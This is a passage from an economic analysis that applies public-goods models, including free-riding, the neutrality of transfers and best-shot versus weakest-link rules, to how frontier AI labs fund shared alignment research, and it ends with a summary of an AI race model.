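The closest case to pure entry is a large company that uses profits from another business to move into frontier AI. Amazon's and Microsoft's work on their own models looks like this, since retail and office software paid for much of it. But Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If the two companies fund their own models with money that would otherwise have gone to those labs, part of the entry is fragmentation.

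A start-up whose founders leave an existing lab is closer to a split than to entry. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. The money they raised counts as entry to the extent that investors would not otherwise have put it into AI, but the researchers who moved only changed labs. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are in limited supply in the short run, however much investors spend. When alignment research is limited by these, a new lab divides existing resources even if all its money is new.

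Merging labs reverses the effect of fragmentation. If two of the five labs combined and the resulting four divided the same 500 units, total funding would rise from 10.87 to 13.51. This gives only limited support for mergers, because the number of labs also affects how hard they race one another, which race models treat separately.

Entry can also reduce a lab's concern for alignment, for example if the lab cares mainly about protecting revenue it must now share. A small reduction outweighs the newcomers' money. Five labs with 100 each fund less in total than one lab would alone if their concern drops from 0.1 to below about 0.093.

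### When labs can use only part of one another's research

Until now, every lab could use all of the research, which was not quite true even of Constitutional AI. Let s be the spillover share, the fraction of one lab's alignment research that the others can use. A lab that gives g then has g + s × (the others' contributions) to work with, and it again keeps k times as much for private use. With n equal labs,

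g = w/(1 + k(1 + s(n − 1)))

For five labs with a = 0.1 and budgets of 100, three values of s give the following.

| Spillover share s | Each lab gives | Research each lab can use | Spending by all five | Efficient amount of usable research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 5.26 | 10.53 | 26.3 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 10.87 | 10.87 | 50 |

With no spillovers, each lab pays for its own research and has nothing to free-ride on. With complete spillovers, each lab spends about a fifth as much and can use 9% more research, so sharing mostly saves the labs money. If each lab kept spending 10, complete sharing would give every lab 50 units of research to use, but no lab has an interest in spending that much.

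If n labs each share a fraction s of their research, they behave exactly like 1 + s(n − 1) labs that share everything. Five labs that share a quarter of their research are therefore equivalent to two, and ten labs that share a tenth are equivalent to 1.9. So if little research spills over, adding labs makes little difference to what each of them contributes.

Whether the public loses when spending falls from 50 to 10.87 depends on how much the five private programmes overlapped. If all five labs were secretly solving the same problems, society mostly saves the cost of repetition, but if they were pursuing different ideas, it loses most of the work. The formula counts units of research and does not account for duplication between them.

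The spillover share is also partly a lab's own choice. Suppose two labs each decide whether to publish before they set their budgets. If both publish, each keeps 94.74 and has 10.53 units of research to use. If only one publishes, the secretive lab reads the other's 10 units, adds 1 of its own, keeps 99 and has 11 units to use. The lab that published keeps 90 and has 10 units, the same as if neither had published. Staying secret therefore leaves a lab better off if its rival publishes, and no worse off otherwise. This holds even though the labs in the example do not compete for customers, because publishing leads the other lab to cut its own research, which leaves less for the publisher to read.

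### What rests on the logarithmic form

The voluntary totals do not depend on the logarithm, which is used for convenience. They require only x = kG, meaning that a lab keeps private use and research in a fixed proportion when a unit of each costs the same. Cornes and Hartley derive a lab's share for a wider family of preferences, with any elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a lab accepts more of one good in place of the other. At equal prices, the share has the same form for every elasticity.

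The efficient level does depend on the elasticity, which measures how strongly labs respond to a lower price. When five labs buy research together, each pays only a fifth of what a unit would cost it alone. The logarithmic form sets the elasticity at 1, which makes the efficient total 50 for five labs with 100 each. With an elasticity of one half it would be about 24, and with an elasticity of 2 about 179. The labs would fund 10.87 in all three cases, so we can't tell from their spending whether they are providing almost half of the efficient level or about a sixteenth of it. The constant 30 in the fragmentation table also depends on the elasticity being 1.

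The ceiling of 11.11 would disappear if labs ran out of private uses for money. Cornes and Hartley point out that a contributor's share need not fall to zero, and give an example in which private spending levels off below the budget. A lab with no private use for more than 95 of its 100 units would give at least 5 whatever the others gave, so ten such labs would fund at least 50. Labs short of computing power are presumably far from that point.

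Labs may also fund research for reasons unrelated to total funding. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, argued that the pure model has little predictive power for charity because it implies that the fraction of people who give shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, then modeled people as also gaining something from giving itself. Selective incentives, such as easier hiring, would affect a lab in much the same way.

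Even a small private benefit of this kind changes the effect of group size. Suppose each lab's weight of 0.1 on research splits into 0.08 on the total and 0.02 on its own contribution. One lab still funds 10, but five labs fund 19.2 and ten fund 30.2, compared with 10.87 and 10.99 in the pure model, and the total keeps growing as more labs enter. The effect of entry therefore depends less on the number of labs than on the share of their alignment spending they would do for their own benefit, which is hard to observe from outside.

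The model also assumes that labs can buy research in any amount, so that ten contributions of 1.1 are as good as one of 11. But exploratory research has large fixed costs, as Trout argues, and a lab may get nothing from a very small team. Suppose ten labs with 100 each must contribute either nothing or at least 5. The equilibrium is then no longer unique. In some equilibria one lab pays 10, and in others two labs pay 5.26 each, while the rest pay nothing. The total hardly changes, but identical labs pay very different amounts.

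## Why unequal labs leave most of the funding to the largest

In the BBV model, equal labs split the cost evenly unless research comes in lumps too big to share. But frontier labs are far from equal, and in the model a lab with 80% of the leader's budget and the same concern for alignment contributes nothing.

### The budget below which a lab pays nothing

A contributing lab keeps kG for private use, where k = (1 − a)/a, and puts the rest of its budget into research. A lab whose whole budget is kG or less has nothing left over, so it contributes nothing. That amount is the contributor threshold. If all labs have the same concern for alignment, they all face the same threshold, and a lab contributes only if

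w > kG

Suppose the richest lab, with a budget of w<sub>1</sub>, pays for all the research. It funds a × w<sub>1</sub>, so the threshold is k × a × w<sub>1</sub> = (1 − a) × w<sub>1</sub>. The richest lab pays alone whenever the second-richest lab's budget is no more than that threshold. With a = 0.1, the second lab pays only if its budget is more than 90% of the richest lab's. If the labs care less about the research, with a = 0.02, the figure rises to 98%.

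The threshold is this high because the leader's research adds to the other labs' full income. A lab with an income of 180 would fund 18 units by itself. Once a leader with an income of 200 has funded 20, the smaller lab has a full income of 200. It wants a tenth of that in research, and 20 units already exist, so it funds none.

Three labs with budgets of 200, 70 and 30 show the result when the gaps are wide.

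| Budget | Would fund alone | Pays | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| 70 | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 30 |

Total funding is 20. Three labs with 100 each would fund only 10.71 from the same combined 300, so inequality nearly doubles the total. The efficient level is 30 in both cases. The largest lab has two thirds of the industry's money and no other lab to rely on, so it behaves much like a single lab. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the model's surprises that making incomes more equal can reduce funding for a public good.

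The leader is still the best off in this example, although Olson wrote of the small exploiting the great. The leader has two thirds of the money and pays for all 20 units of research. All three labs can use that research, and the leader has more left for private use than either of the others. Faias and colleagues show that this holds generally when preferences are the same. Everyone above the threshold ends up with the same private use and is equally well off, and everyone below it is worse off.

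### Newcomers that change almost nothing

If a fourth lab enters with a budget of 150, the industry's resources grow by half, but total funding stays at 20. The new lab contributes nothing because its budget is below the threshold of 180.

If the newcomer has 190 instead, it does contribute. The two richest labs have 390 between them, and total funding is 390/(1 + 2 × 9), or 20.53. The newcomer pays 5.26 and the leader cuts its payment from 20 to 15.26, so nine tenths of the newcomer's contribution just replaces money the leader would have paid. Although the industry has 63% more resources than before, research funding rises by less than 3%.

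A newcomer raises the total substantially only if it is richer than the leader. A lab with 400 would fund 40 and raise the threshold to 360. The old leader, which had paid the entire cost until then, would stop funding.

New labs that bring their own resources never lower total funding, provided that alignment research and the labs' private spending are both normal goods. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, prove this for any mix of budgets and preferences. The result does not cover an existing lab splitting into smaller ones.

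### A poorer lab that pays for everything

The largest contributor is not always the richest lab. Consider a lab with a budget of 200 and a = 0.05, and another with a budget of 70 and a = 0.3. Alone, the richer lab would fund 10 units of research and the poorer lab would fund 21. At a total of 21, the richer lab would want to keep 19 units for every unit of research, or 399, about twice its budget. It therefore contributes nothing, and the poorer lab funds all 21 units and keeps 49.

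This is closer to exploitation in Olson's sense, because the lab with nearly three times the money keeps all of it and uses research that the other lab paid for.

When labs differ in concern, each has its own threshold, so ranking them by budget no longer identifies the contributors. Andreoni and McGuire instead rank each person by how much others must provide before that person stops contributing, which they call the "free rider inducing supply". In the example this is the dropout value, w/k, which is 10.53 for the richer lab and 30 for the poorer one.

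Bergstrom, Blume and Varian had suggested picking a set of contributors, working out how much they would fund, and checking that nobody in the set would rather stop and nobody outside it would rather start. If the check fails, one tries another set. With nine labs there are 511 possible sets. Andreoni and McGuire's method needs only one pass down the ranking. The person at the top always contributes. For each of the others, one calculates how much money the group down to and including that person would need to sustain the total funding at which that person would stop contributing. If the group has less than that, the person contributes. If it has enough, that person and everyone further down free-ride.

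Adding two more labs to the example shows how this works.

| Budget | Concern a | Stops paying at a total of | Money needed for that total | Money the group has | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.3 | 30 | – | 70 | 15.91 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 25 | 183 | 170 | 7.27 |
| 190 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 345 | 360 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10.5 | – | – | 0 |

The second lab contributes because the top two labs are 13 units short of the level at which it would contribute nothing. The third does not contribute because the top three are 15 units above the level for it, and the fourth, which is smaller still, does not contribute either. Total funding is 23.18, all of it paid by the two largest labs.

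### Whether the leader can refuse to pay

In these examples the labs decide at the same time. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian examined what changes when one party moves first and the others can see its choice. He studied computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of several people. He found that moving first is always an advantage, and that total effort is the same as or lower than when everyone decides at once. If the party that values reliability most moves first, it may be able to leave all the work to another.

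In the log example with a = 0.1, suppose that a leader with a budget of 200 could commit to contributing nothing. A second lab with a budget of 100 would then fund 10 units. The leader prefers 10 free units to 20 that it pays for, so it would make that commitment, and total funding would fall by half. If the second lab had only 70, it would fund 7 units, and the leader would rather pay for 20. The leader would commit to contributing nothing only if the second lab's budget were above about 77.5.

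The leader has to commit to its refusal, however, because it would want to add more funding once the second lab has funded 10 units. A lab might do this by signing long contracts that reserve its computing power for products. Without such a commitment, the other labs can expect it to pay eventually.

### Large groups and Andreoni's objection

Andreoni found that a smaller fraction of members contributes in larger groups, and this follows from the contributor threshold. Suppose labs with a = 0.1 have budgets that rise in equal steps up to 200. With ten labs, the budgets are 20, 40, 60 and so on.

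| Labs | Contributors | Contributing fraction | Total funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 21.9 |

A larger group has more members with budgets close to the top. Their contributions increase total funding, which raises the threshold from 180 to 197, so only members within a few units of the top budget still contribute. If concern also varies, the remaining contributors are those with the highest dropout values, whether because they are rich or because they care a great deal. There are too few frontier labs for the limiting result to apply, but a small group can also have a single contributor, as happens with three labs whose budgets are 200, 70 and 30.

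Real giving is far more widespread than the model predicts, which was Andreoni's objection to it. He later noted in *Charitable Giving* (2007) that almost 70% of US households report giving to charity. The 400 richest tax filers accounted for about 7% of individual giving in 2000, a large share for so few people but far from all of it. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in a later survey also called *Charitable Giving*, add that giving has become more concentrated among the wealthy, which fits the direction of the model's prediction but not its extreme form.

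*Andreoni–McGuire algorithm and the limits of warm-glow giving* (Yildirim, 2014) extends the ranking procedure to people who also value giving itself, some of whom keep giving however much others provide. Suppose the three labs with 200, 70 and 30 again each split their weight of 0.1 into 0.08 on total funding and 0.02 on their own contribution. All three then pay something, but the leader still pays about 86% of the total.

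People may also give to make up for harm they cause. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) models people who contribute partly for this reason, as buyers of carbon offsets do, and finds that average donations do not fall to zero as the group grows. A lab whose leaders think its own models add to the danger would have a similar motive, which would grow with the lab's activity.

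The charity figures are better evidence about households than about companies, which supplied only 5% of US giving in 2005. Andreoni and Payne stress that people seldom give unless asked and that they care how others will see them. A lab's staff may feel the same urges, but the lab also answers to investors, so its behavior may be closer to the plain model than a household's is.

### Labs with different missions

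Some frontier labs belong to companies that make their money from other businesses, as Google does from advertising. Others, such as Anthropic, are smaller and present safety as part of their purpose. If that difference in purpose is real, the example in which the poorer lab pays for everything may describe the industry better than the one in which the richest lab does.

How well the model fits depends on what counts as a lab's budget. In the model, that budget is everything the decision-maker could move into alignment research. Google's budget includes its advertising profits if executives at the parent company decide, but it is much smaller if the head of the AI division decides with a fixed allocation. Google could therefore be above or below the threshold depending on who decides.

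Stated missions are also weak evidence of concern. In the model, a lab with a concern of a = 0.3 that pays alone spends 30% of its resources on shared research, and a lab can write a strong mission statement without spending anything close to that share. The lab with resources of 70 needs a concern of at least 0.15 to pay for all the shared research when its rival has resources of 200 and a concern of 0.05, a third as much.

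Funding that comes from one keen lab also depends on that lab's finances. If its budget fell from 70 to 30, total funding would drop from 21 to 10.3, even though the rich lab would start to contribute 4.33. Spending 30% of its money on research everyone can use also leaves the keen lab less for its own products, which makes a fall in its budget more likely if customers or investors go elsewhere.

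The lab that most wants the research done may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. Varian shows that the party with higher costs can end up doing all the work. A rich lab that already has very large models may be able to run experiments that require them for far less than a small lab can.

Incomplete spillovers weaken this result but don't eliminate it. If labs can use only a quarter of one another's research, the lab with 70 in the first example gets too little from the others and spends 2.6 on its own research. The leader spends 19.4, or 88% of the total, and the lab with 30 still spends nothing. The prediction that small labs pay exactly zero is therefore fragile, but the model still predicts that the leader pays most of the total, both with incomplete spillovers and when labs are also motivated to give for its own sake.

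### When only the best result counts

So far, each lab's contribution has added to the total. This suits research that accumulates, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, where one lab's tests can catch faults that another's miss. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules, under which everyone gets the benefit of only the largest contribution (best-shot) or only the smallest (weakest-link). He found that the shortfall tends to be worse under best-shot than when contributions add up, and much milder under weakest-link. Harrison and Hirshleifer report the same pattern of free-riding in their experiments, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

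Hirshleifer expected the best-shot rule to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it. A reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its goals would be such a prize. Once one lab publishes a method that works, a worse method from another lab adds little. The same is partly true of training methods like Constitutional AI, because a developer will usually pick the best published method instead of using all of them.

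*Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) shows that exactly one party pays in every best-shot equilibrium, and that it pays what it would have paid alone. With budgets of 200, 70 and 30, the leader still pays 20. If the second lab has 100, there are two equilibria. Either the leader pays 20, or the second lab pays 10 and the leader pays nothing. The threshold for the second lab's budget is again 77.5, because the leader is again choosing between a free result from the other lab and a better one it pays for. By contrast, when contributions add up and labs decide simultaneously, a leader with 200 is certain to pay even if the other lab has 100.

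Once a rival's budget is more than about 39% of the leader's, the leader thus pays for either all of the research or none of it. Each lab would like the other to pay, and the model does not determine which will. Cornes and Hartley give an example in which a lab can gain by giving its rival money, because the gift settles who pays. Two players have 8 each, and each values an outcome at its private use times the public good. If the first player pays, it contributes 4 and gets 4 × 4 = 16, while the other gets 8 × 4 = 32. If the first player instead gives 4 to the second, their budgets become 4 and 12, and only the second is now willing to pay. It contributes 6, so the first gets 4 × 6 = 24 and the second gets 6 × 6 = 36, both more than when the first player pays.

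The best-shot rule simplifies real searches, where nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. Five labs that try five different approaches have a better chance of finding a working method than one lab that tries one. To the extent that this matters, smaller labs' efforts add something even when the leader spends more.

### When the weakest lab sets the level for everyone

The weakest-link rule fits situations in which any one party can spoil the result for all. It does not fit alignment research itself, because one lab's poor paper does not ruin another's good one, but it may fit how labs apply that research. If a badly trained model from any one lab could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the lab that is least careful with its models.

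With budgets of 200, 70 and 30 and a = 0.1, the labs would choose levels of care costing 20, 7 and 3 if each were alone. No lab gains from taking more care than the least careful one, so the common level cannot exceed 3. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, places the equilibrium at this upper limit, the lowest of the three preferred levels. The largest lab then pays 3 instead of 20. That is 1.5% of its budget, compared with 10% for the smallest lab.

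Inequality has the opposite effect here from the one it has on shared research. Three labs with budgets of 100 each would all choose 10, the efficient level. With budgets of 200, 70 and 30, the efficient level is still 10, but the labs reach only 3. Adding a fourth lab with a budget of 10 would lower the level to 1, even though the new lab brings more money. Varian argues that as more randomly drawn participants join a system, it becomes more reliable if their efforts add up and less reliable if its reliability depends on the weakest link.

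Even equal labs may not reach the best outcome. Any common level between 0 and 10 is an equilibrium, since no lab gains by being more careful than the rest. Cornes and Hartley mention that experiments have given only qualified support to the idea that people settle on the best equilibrium. They also study rules very close to weakest-link, under which one party's extra effort makes up slightly for another's slack. These rules have only one equilibrium. For three equal labs with 100 each, it approaches a level of 3.57, not 10, as the rule approaches weakest-link. The level is this low because a lab that cuts its effort a little bears only a third of the loss, as the others' effort partly covers for it. With ten labs, the level would be 1.1. The mild shortfall that Hirshleifer found therefore depends on the rule being exactly weakest-link.

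The leader can take back the burden by doing the smallest lab's work, for example by testing that lab's models and supplying training data at the leader's own expense. Giving the lab money would not be worthwhile, because the lab would keep nine tenths of each unit for private use. If the leader covers the smallest lab's care in full, the limit becomes the 7 units that the middle lab is willing to spend on itself. The leader then pays 7 for its own models and 7 for the smallest lab's. It is better off paying 14 for a level of 7 than 3 for a level of 3.

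## When moving resources between labs leaves the total unchanged

A small transfer between equal labs leaves total research funding unchanged. If three labs with budgets of 100 each fund a total of 10.71 units of research, and one gives a unit of its budget to another, the total stays at 10.71. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that transfers often have no effect on the total, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the result three years later. Economists had assumed that a transfer would change the total, because people differ in how much of an extra dollar they would give to a public good. Large differences between budgets do matter. When one of the three labs has two thirds of the money, research funding is nearly twice what it would be if the labs were equal.

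### The neutrality theorem and its proof

Suppose the labs are in a Nash equilibrium, and resources then move among those that contribute to shared research. If no lab loses more than it was contributing, there is a new equilibrium in which each lab changes its contribution by exactly the amount it gained or lost. The total contributed and each lab's private use stay the same.

A lab that receives one unit from another lab adds the whole unit to its research, whether its concern for alignment is high (a = 0.3) or low (a = 0.02). The lab with a = 0.02 would put only a fiftieth of an ordinary windfall into research. With a transfer, however, the other labs' contributions fall by one unit as its own budget rises by one, so its full income stays the same. It therefore wants the same total research and the same private use as before, and it can have both only by spending the whole unit on research.

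For the proof, let d be the change in a lab's resources, negative if it loses. These changes add up to zero across labs. Suppose each lab that contributed g now contributes g + d.

1. Every lab can do this, because none lost more than g, so g + d is never negative.
2. Total research is the same, because the changes add up to zero.
3. A lab's private use is (w + d) − (g + d) = w − g, as before.
4. No lab gains by choosing differently. Its full income is the same, so it faces the same trade-off between private use and total research. The one difference is that a lab cannot push total research below what the others give. For a lab that lost money, this limit is now tighter. It has fewer options than before, and its old choice is still the best of them. For a lab that gained money, the limit is looser, which allows more private use and less research. If the lab preferred that, it would also have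 preferred a small step in the same direction before the transfer, and it could have taken that step by cutting its contribution a little.

The last step assumes that a lab likes a mixture of two equally good options at least as much as either one. The recipient must already be a contributor because a lab that gives nothing has no contribution to cut, so it may want more private use than its resources allowed before the transfer. When research and private use are both normal goods, the equilibrium is unique, so the labs cannot settle on a different total after the transfer.

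Warr's own proof adds up the labs' budgets. In the running example, m contributors with the same concern fund G = W/(1 + mk), where W is their combined budget, so G doesn't depend on how W is split among them.

### How much can move

With a = 0.1, labs A, B and C respond to transfers as follows.

| Budgets of A, B, C | Contributions | Total | Private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 3.57, 3.57, 3.57 | 10.71 | 96.43 each |
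| 101, 100, 99 | 4.57, 3.57, 2.57 | 10.71 | 96.43 each |
| 102, 100, 98 | 5.57, 3.57, 1.57 | 10.71 | 96.43 each |
| 107, 100, 93 | 8.95, 1.95, 0 | 10.89 | 98.05, 98.05, 93 |

In the last row, 5 more units move from C to A. C was contributing only 1.57, so it cannot cover the loss by cutting research alone, and its private use also falls. A puts part of what it receives into research.

A contributor can lose at most its whole contribution without disturbing the equilibrium, which Ley shows geometrically for two contributors. This limit is very low when labs contribute little. For equal labs with budgets of 100 each, it is 3.57 with three labs, 2.17 with five and 1.10 with ten. If three labs have a concern of only 0.02, it is 0.68, so a transfer of about 1% of a budget can exceed it.

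A transfer just outside the range still changes the total only a little. Moving those 5 units from C to A raises research by 1.7%. But if C started with 100 and gave A 50, A would pay for all the research and the total would be 15.

### Transfers that involve labs that pay nothing

With budgets of 200, 70 and 30, only the largest lab is above the contributor threshold, and it funds 20 units. If 10 units move to it from the lab with 70, it funds 21. If it gives 10 units to that lab instead, it funds 19. A transfer between the two smaller labs changes their private use but leaves the total at 20, a result Faias and colleagues call partial neutrality.

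Labs that fund no alignment research may even gain by giving money to the one that does. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which several non-contributors each give one dollar to a contributor, who spends part of the combined money on the public good. If there are enough non-contributors, the extra public good is worth more to each of them than the dollar it gave.

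With a = 0.1 and one contributor, this takes more than ten donors, because the contributor spends only a tenth of what it receives on research, and a unit of research is worth less than a unit of money to a lab that chooses not to fund it. With a = 1/3, it takes more than three. The donors also have to agree to act together, since none of them would gain by giving alone. Among four to twelve frontier labs with little concern for alignment, such a scheme almost certainly would not leave the donors better off.

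### Compute deals, investments, staff moves and taxes

A compute deal transfers resources between labs if it includes a discount, but not if it is at the market price, because the seller then receives the full worth of the computing power in money. Suppose three labs with 100 each contribute 3.57 each to shared alignment research, and lab A then rents computing power worth 20 to lab C for 18. A's loss of 2 is within the neutral range, so A cuts its contribution by 2 and C adds 2. With a discount of 5, A would stop contributing. If the seller is a cloud company that funds no shared alignment research, the discount raises the total, but by at most a tenth of its value when a = 0.1.

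An investment moves cash now in return for a share of later profits. The theorem covers it only if the investor was contributing at least as much to shared research as it pays for the stake, which is unlikely for a sizable stake in a frontier lab. If the investor was contributing nothing and the lab it invests in does contribute, total funding rises. That may describe Amazon's investment in Anthropic or Microsoft's in OpenAI, depending on how much Amazon and Microsoft contribute to shared research. The BBV model also leaves out the investor's interest in the other lab's private use.

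Staff who can work on either products or alignment are a resource like money. If one of them moves between two contributing labs, the theorem implies that the lab she left cuts its shared research by one person's work and the lab she joined adds the same amount. If she joins a lab that contributes nothing, the total falls only slightly, because the lab she left moves some product staff into alignment to make up most of the gap. This assumes that staff can switch easily between products and alignment, which is doubtful for specialists. The theorem doesn't cover researchers who leave to found a new lab, because the number of labs changes.

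A tax can also leave the total unchanged. If a government takes 2 units from each of three equal labs and spends the 6 on research that all can use, each lab cuts its own contribution from 3.57 to 1.57, and the total stays at 10.71. Faias and colleagues trace this complete crowding-out to work by Warr and by Russell Roberts in the early 1980s. A tax of 5 per lab raises the total to 15, because it takes more than the labs were giving and they have no contributions left to cut. Taxing a lab that contributes nothing also raises the total, but only a little. If the government takes 10 from the lab with 70 and spends it on research, the leader with 200 cuts its own spending from 20 to 11, and the total rises by 1.

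### When some labs do the research more cheaply

The theorem assumes that a unit of research costs every lab the same. Write c for a lab's cost per unit. A contributing lab then keeps k × c × G for private use and buys w/c − kG units of research. Adding this up over m contributors gives

G = Σ(w/c)/(1 + mk)

The distribution of money now matters, because money buys more research at a lab with lower costs. Suppose that labs A and B each have a budget of 100, and that a unit of research costs A 1 and B 0.95. Together they fund 10.803 units. If A gives B 2 units of its budget, the total rises to 10.809. Cornes and Hartley show that a transfer like this makes every contributor better off, including the one that gives up the money, though the gain in this case is tiny.

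Larger cost differences change who contributes. If B's cost is 0.8, B funds 12.5 units of research and A pays nothing. Moving 10 units of budget from A to B then raises total research to 13.75, but A ends up worse off because it gives up a tenth of its private use and gets only a tenth more research. With equal budgets and a = 0.1, a lab stops contributing once its cost is about 11% above the cheapest lab's. Labs differ in experience and computing power, so gaps of that size are plausible.

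Becoming better at shared research can leave a lab worse off. Cornes and Hartley work out a case with four players who each have a budget of 1 and a payoff equal to their private spending times the total public good. When a unit of the public good costs every player 1, each gets a payoff of 0.64. If one player's cost halves, the other three stop contributing. That player's payoff falls to 0.5, while each of the others gets 1. A lab in this position has a reason not to improve its methods unless it can keep the improvement to itself or gains something else from the work.

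### When a lab values its own research

Shared research may also bring its funder a private benefit, such as easier hiring. Cornes and Sandler studied public goods with a private by-product in *Easy Riders and Public Goods* (1984), with applications including military spending by allies and saving. In the saving application, redistributing income leaves the total unchanged only if saving brings no private by-product.

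If labs also benefit from their own contributions, the total depends on which lab loses the money. Andreoni found that total provision rises when income moves from less altruistic givers to more altruistic ones. An altruistic giver here cares about the total, whoever provides it, while a less altruistic one also cares about its own gift.

For example, suppose A puts its whole weight of 0.1 on total research, and B puts 0.08 on the total and 0.02 on its own contribution. With budgets of 100 each, A gives 2.57 and B gives 8.26, for a total of 10.83. If 2 units move from B to A, A raises its contribution by 0.84, and B cuts its contribution by only 0.71 because it also values the research it funds itself. The total rises to 10.96, although A was giving less than a third as much as B.

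Incomplete spillovers also make the benefits of research partly private. Suppose that five labs have budgets of 100 each and can use a quarter of one another's research, so that each spends 5.26 on research. A lab that loses one unit to another lab cuts research by only 0.13 and private use by 0.87, so the transfer leaves it worse off. Total research spending is still 26.3, because a recipient with the same concern for alignment adds 0.13. The total stays the same for transfers of up to 40.8, compared with 2.17 when spillovers are complete.

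If the labs differ in concern, however, moving money between them changes total spending. If total spending stayed the same, a lab with a = 0.1 would cut its research by 0.13 units for each unit of money it lost, and a lab with a = 0.2 would add 0.25 units for each unit it received. Because the increase would exceed the cut, moving money to the lab that cares more about alignment raises total spending. When spillovers are complete, the same transfer has no effect.

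### When labs don't know one another's budgets

Neutrality also relies on each lab knowing that the others have changed their contributions. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, assume that each party knows its own income but only the probability distribution of the others' incomes. In their model, lump-sum taxes are still neutral if they fall on parties that would contribute at any income, but redistribution that makes incomes less variable may not be neutral.

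To see why, suppose that three labs each have a budget of 50 or 150 with equal probability. Each lab values an outcome at x⁹ × G, which ranks outcomes that are certain as the logarithmic form does with a = 0.1. A lab with 50 gives nothing and a lab with 150 gives 7.89, so the expected total is 11.84. A government then takes half of every budget and returns an equal share of the expected revenue to each lab, leaving each with 75 or 125. The average budget is still 100 and every lab now gives something, but the expected total falls to 10.71. The total was higher before because a lab cannot give less than nothing, so a low budget reduced its contribution by less than a high one raised it.

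Barbieri and Malueg also give an example in which a proportional tax crowds out more private contributions than the government spends, so total provision falls. With lump-sum taxes and full information, total provision at worst stays the same.

### Several kinds of research and changing prices

Warr's proof covers only one public good, but labs fund several kinds of alignment research, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous behaviour. According to Faias and colleagues, Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya later found that neutrality still holds if some contributor links the different goods.

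Suppose lab A funds only interpretability, lab C funds only testing, and lab B funds both. If one unit moves from A to C, A cuts interpretability by one, C adds one to testing, and B moves one from testing to interpretability, so both totals stay the same. If no lab funds both, the transfer increases testing and reduces interpretability.

If every lab takes prices as given, a transfer among contributors does not change those prices, because no lab's private purchases change. But *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails, even among identical contributors, if they take account of how their contributions affect the prices of private goods. Frontier labs probably do, because they buy enough chips and hire enough specialists to affect chip prices and wages. Transfers among labs that contribute nothing can also change the total, because they may raise the price of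 something that contributors need.

### How far labs would offset a transfer

Exact neutrality probably describes few real transfers between AI labs. Most labs likely spend a small part of their budgets on research that others can fully use, and any sizable transfer would exceed that amount. Even for smaller transfers, labs would have to watch one another's alignment spending closely to offset the change, and they publish papers more readily than budgets.

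The weaker claim that contributors offset much of any change is more plausible. With a = 0.1 and complete spillovers, moving one unit of resources from a non-contributor to a sole contributor raises total research by 0.1. If the recipient is one of three contributors, the total rises by only 0.036, because the other two cut back. Unconditional funding for a lab that already contributes would therefore add little alignment research, unless much of that lab's research is useful mainly to itself.

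The evidence from outside AI is mixed. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which transfers left group totals unchanged, even though individuals adjusted their contributions less than the theory predicts. Barbieri and Malueg cite field studies in which greater inequality raised voluntary contributions, lowered them or had no detectable effect.

Faias and colleagues point out that neutrality also implies a contributor gains just as much when another contributor receives an extra dollar as when it receives the dollar itself, because total funding and the first contributor's private spending rise by the same amounts either way. This is hard to believe of rival companies. A lab that competes for customers would much rather have the money itself, since a rival could use it to take some of its sales.

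## Models in which labs also race for a prize

In the BBV model, a lab that spends less on alignment research hurts the others only by leaving them less research to use. Real labs also compete with each other, and computing power that a lab keeps for product work or its next model can win it customers from a rival and possibly a lasting lead.

Rivalry can widen the gap between actual and efficient funding without changing what any lab spends. Suppose five labs each have a budget of 100, a = 0.1, and a lab that keeps x for private use values it at ln x − ½ ln x̄ instead of ln x, where x̄ is what each of its rivals keeps. A lab cannot control x̄, so it still keeps 97.83 and total funding is still 10.87. But when all five labs keep more, the rivals' increases cancel half of each lab's private gain, so the efficient total rises from 50 to 91.

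A prize for arriving first does more damage because it also raises the marginal value of a lab's spending on speed. In most models of such races, safety effort means the care a lab takes with its own AI, not research that others can use. These models are relevant to alignment funding mainly because they show what a lab gives up when it spends on anything other than speed.

### An early model with any number of teams

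Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If it is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

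Suppose skill varies evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A little more safety helps a team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit of safety, however many teams there are, and each lost win costs e times the safety level s. These balance when 1/n = e × s/μ, so

s = μ/(ne)

or 1, if that is smaller. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Safety is higher when skill matters more, because a small sacrifice of safety then wins fewer races. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's skill.

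### A fixed pool divided between speed and safety

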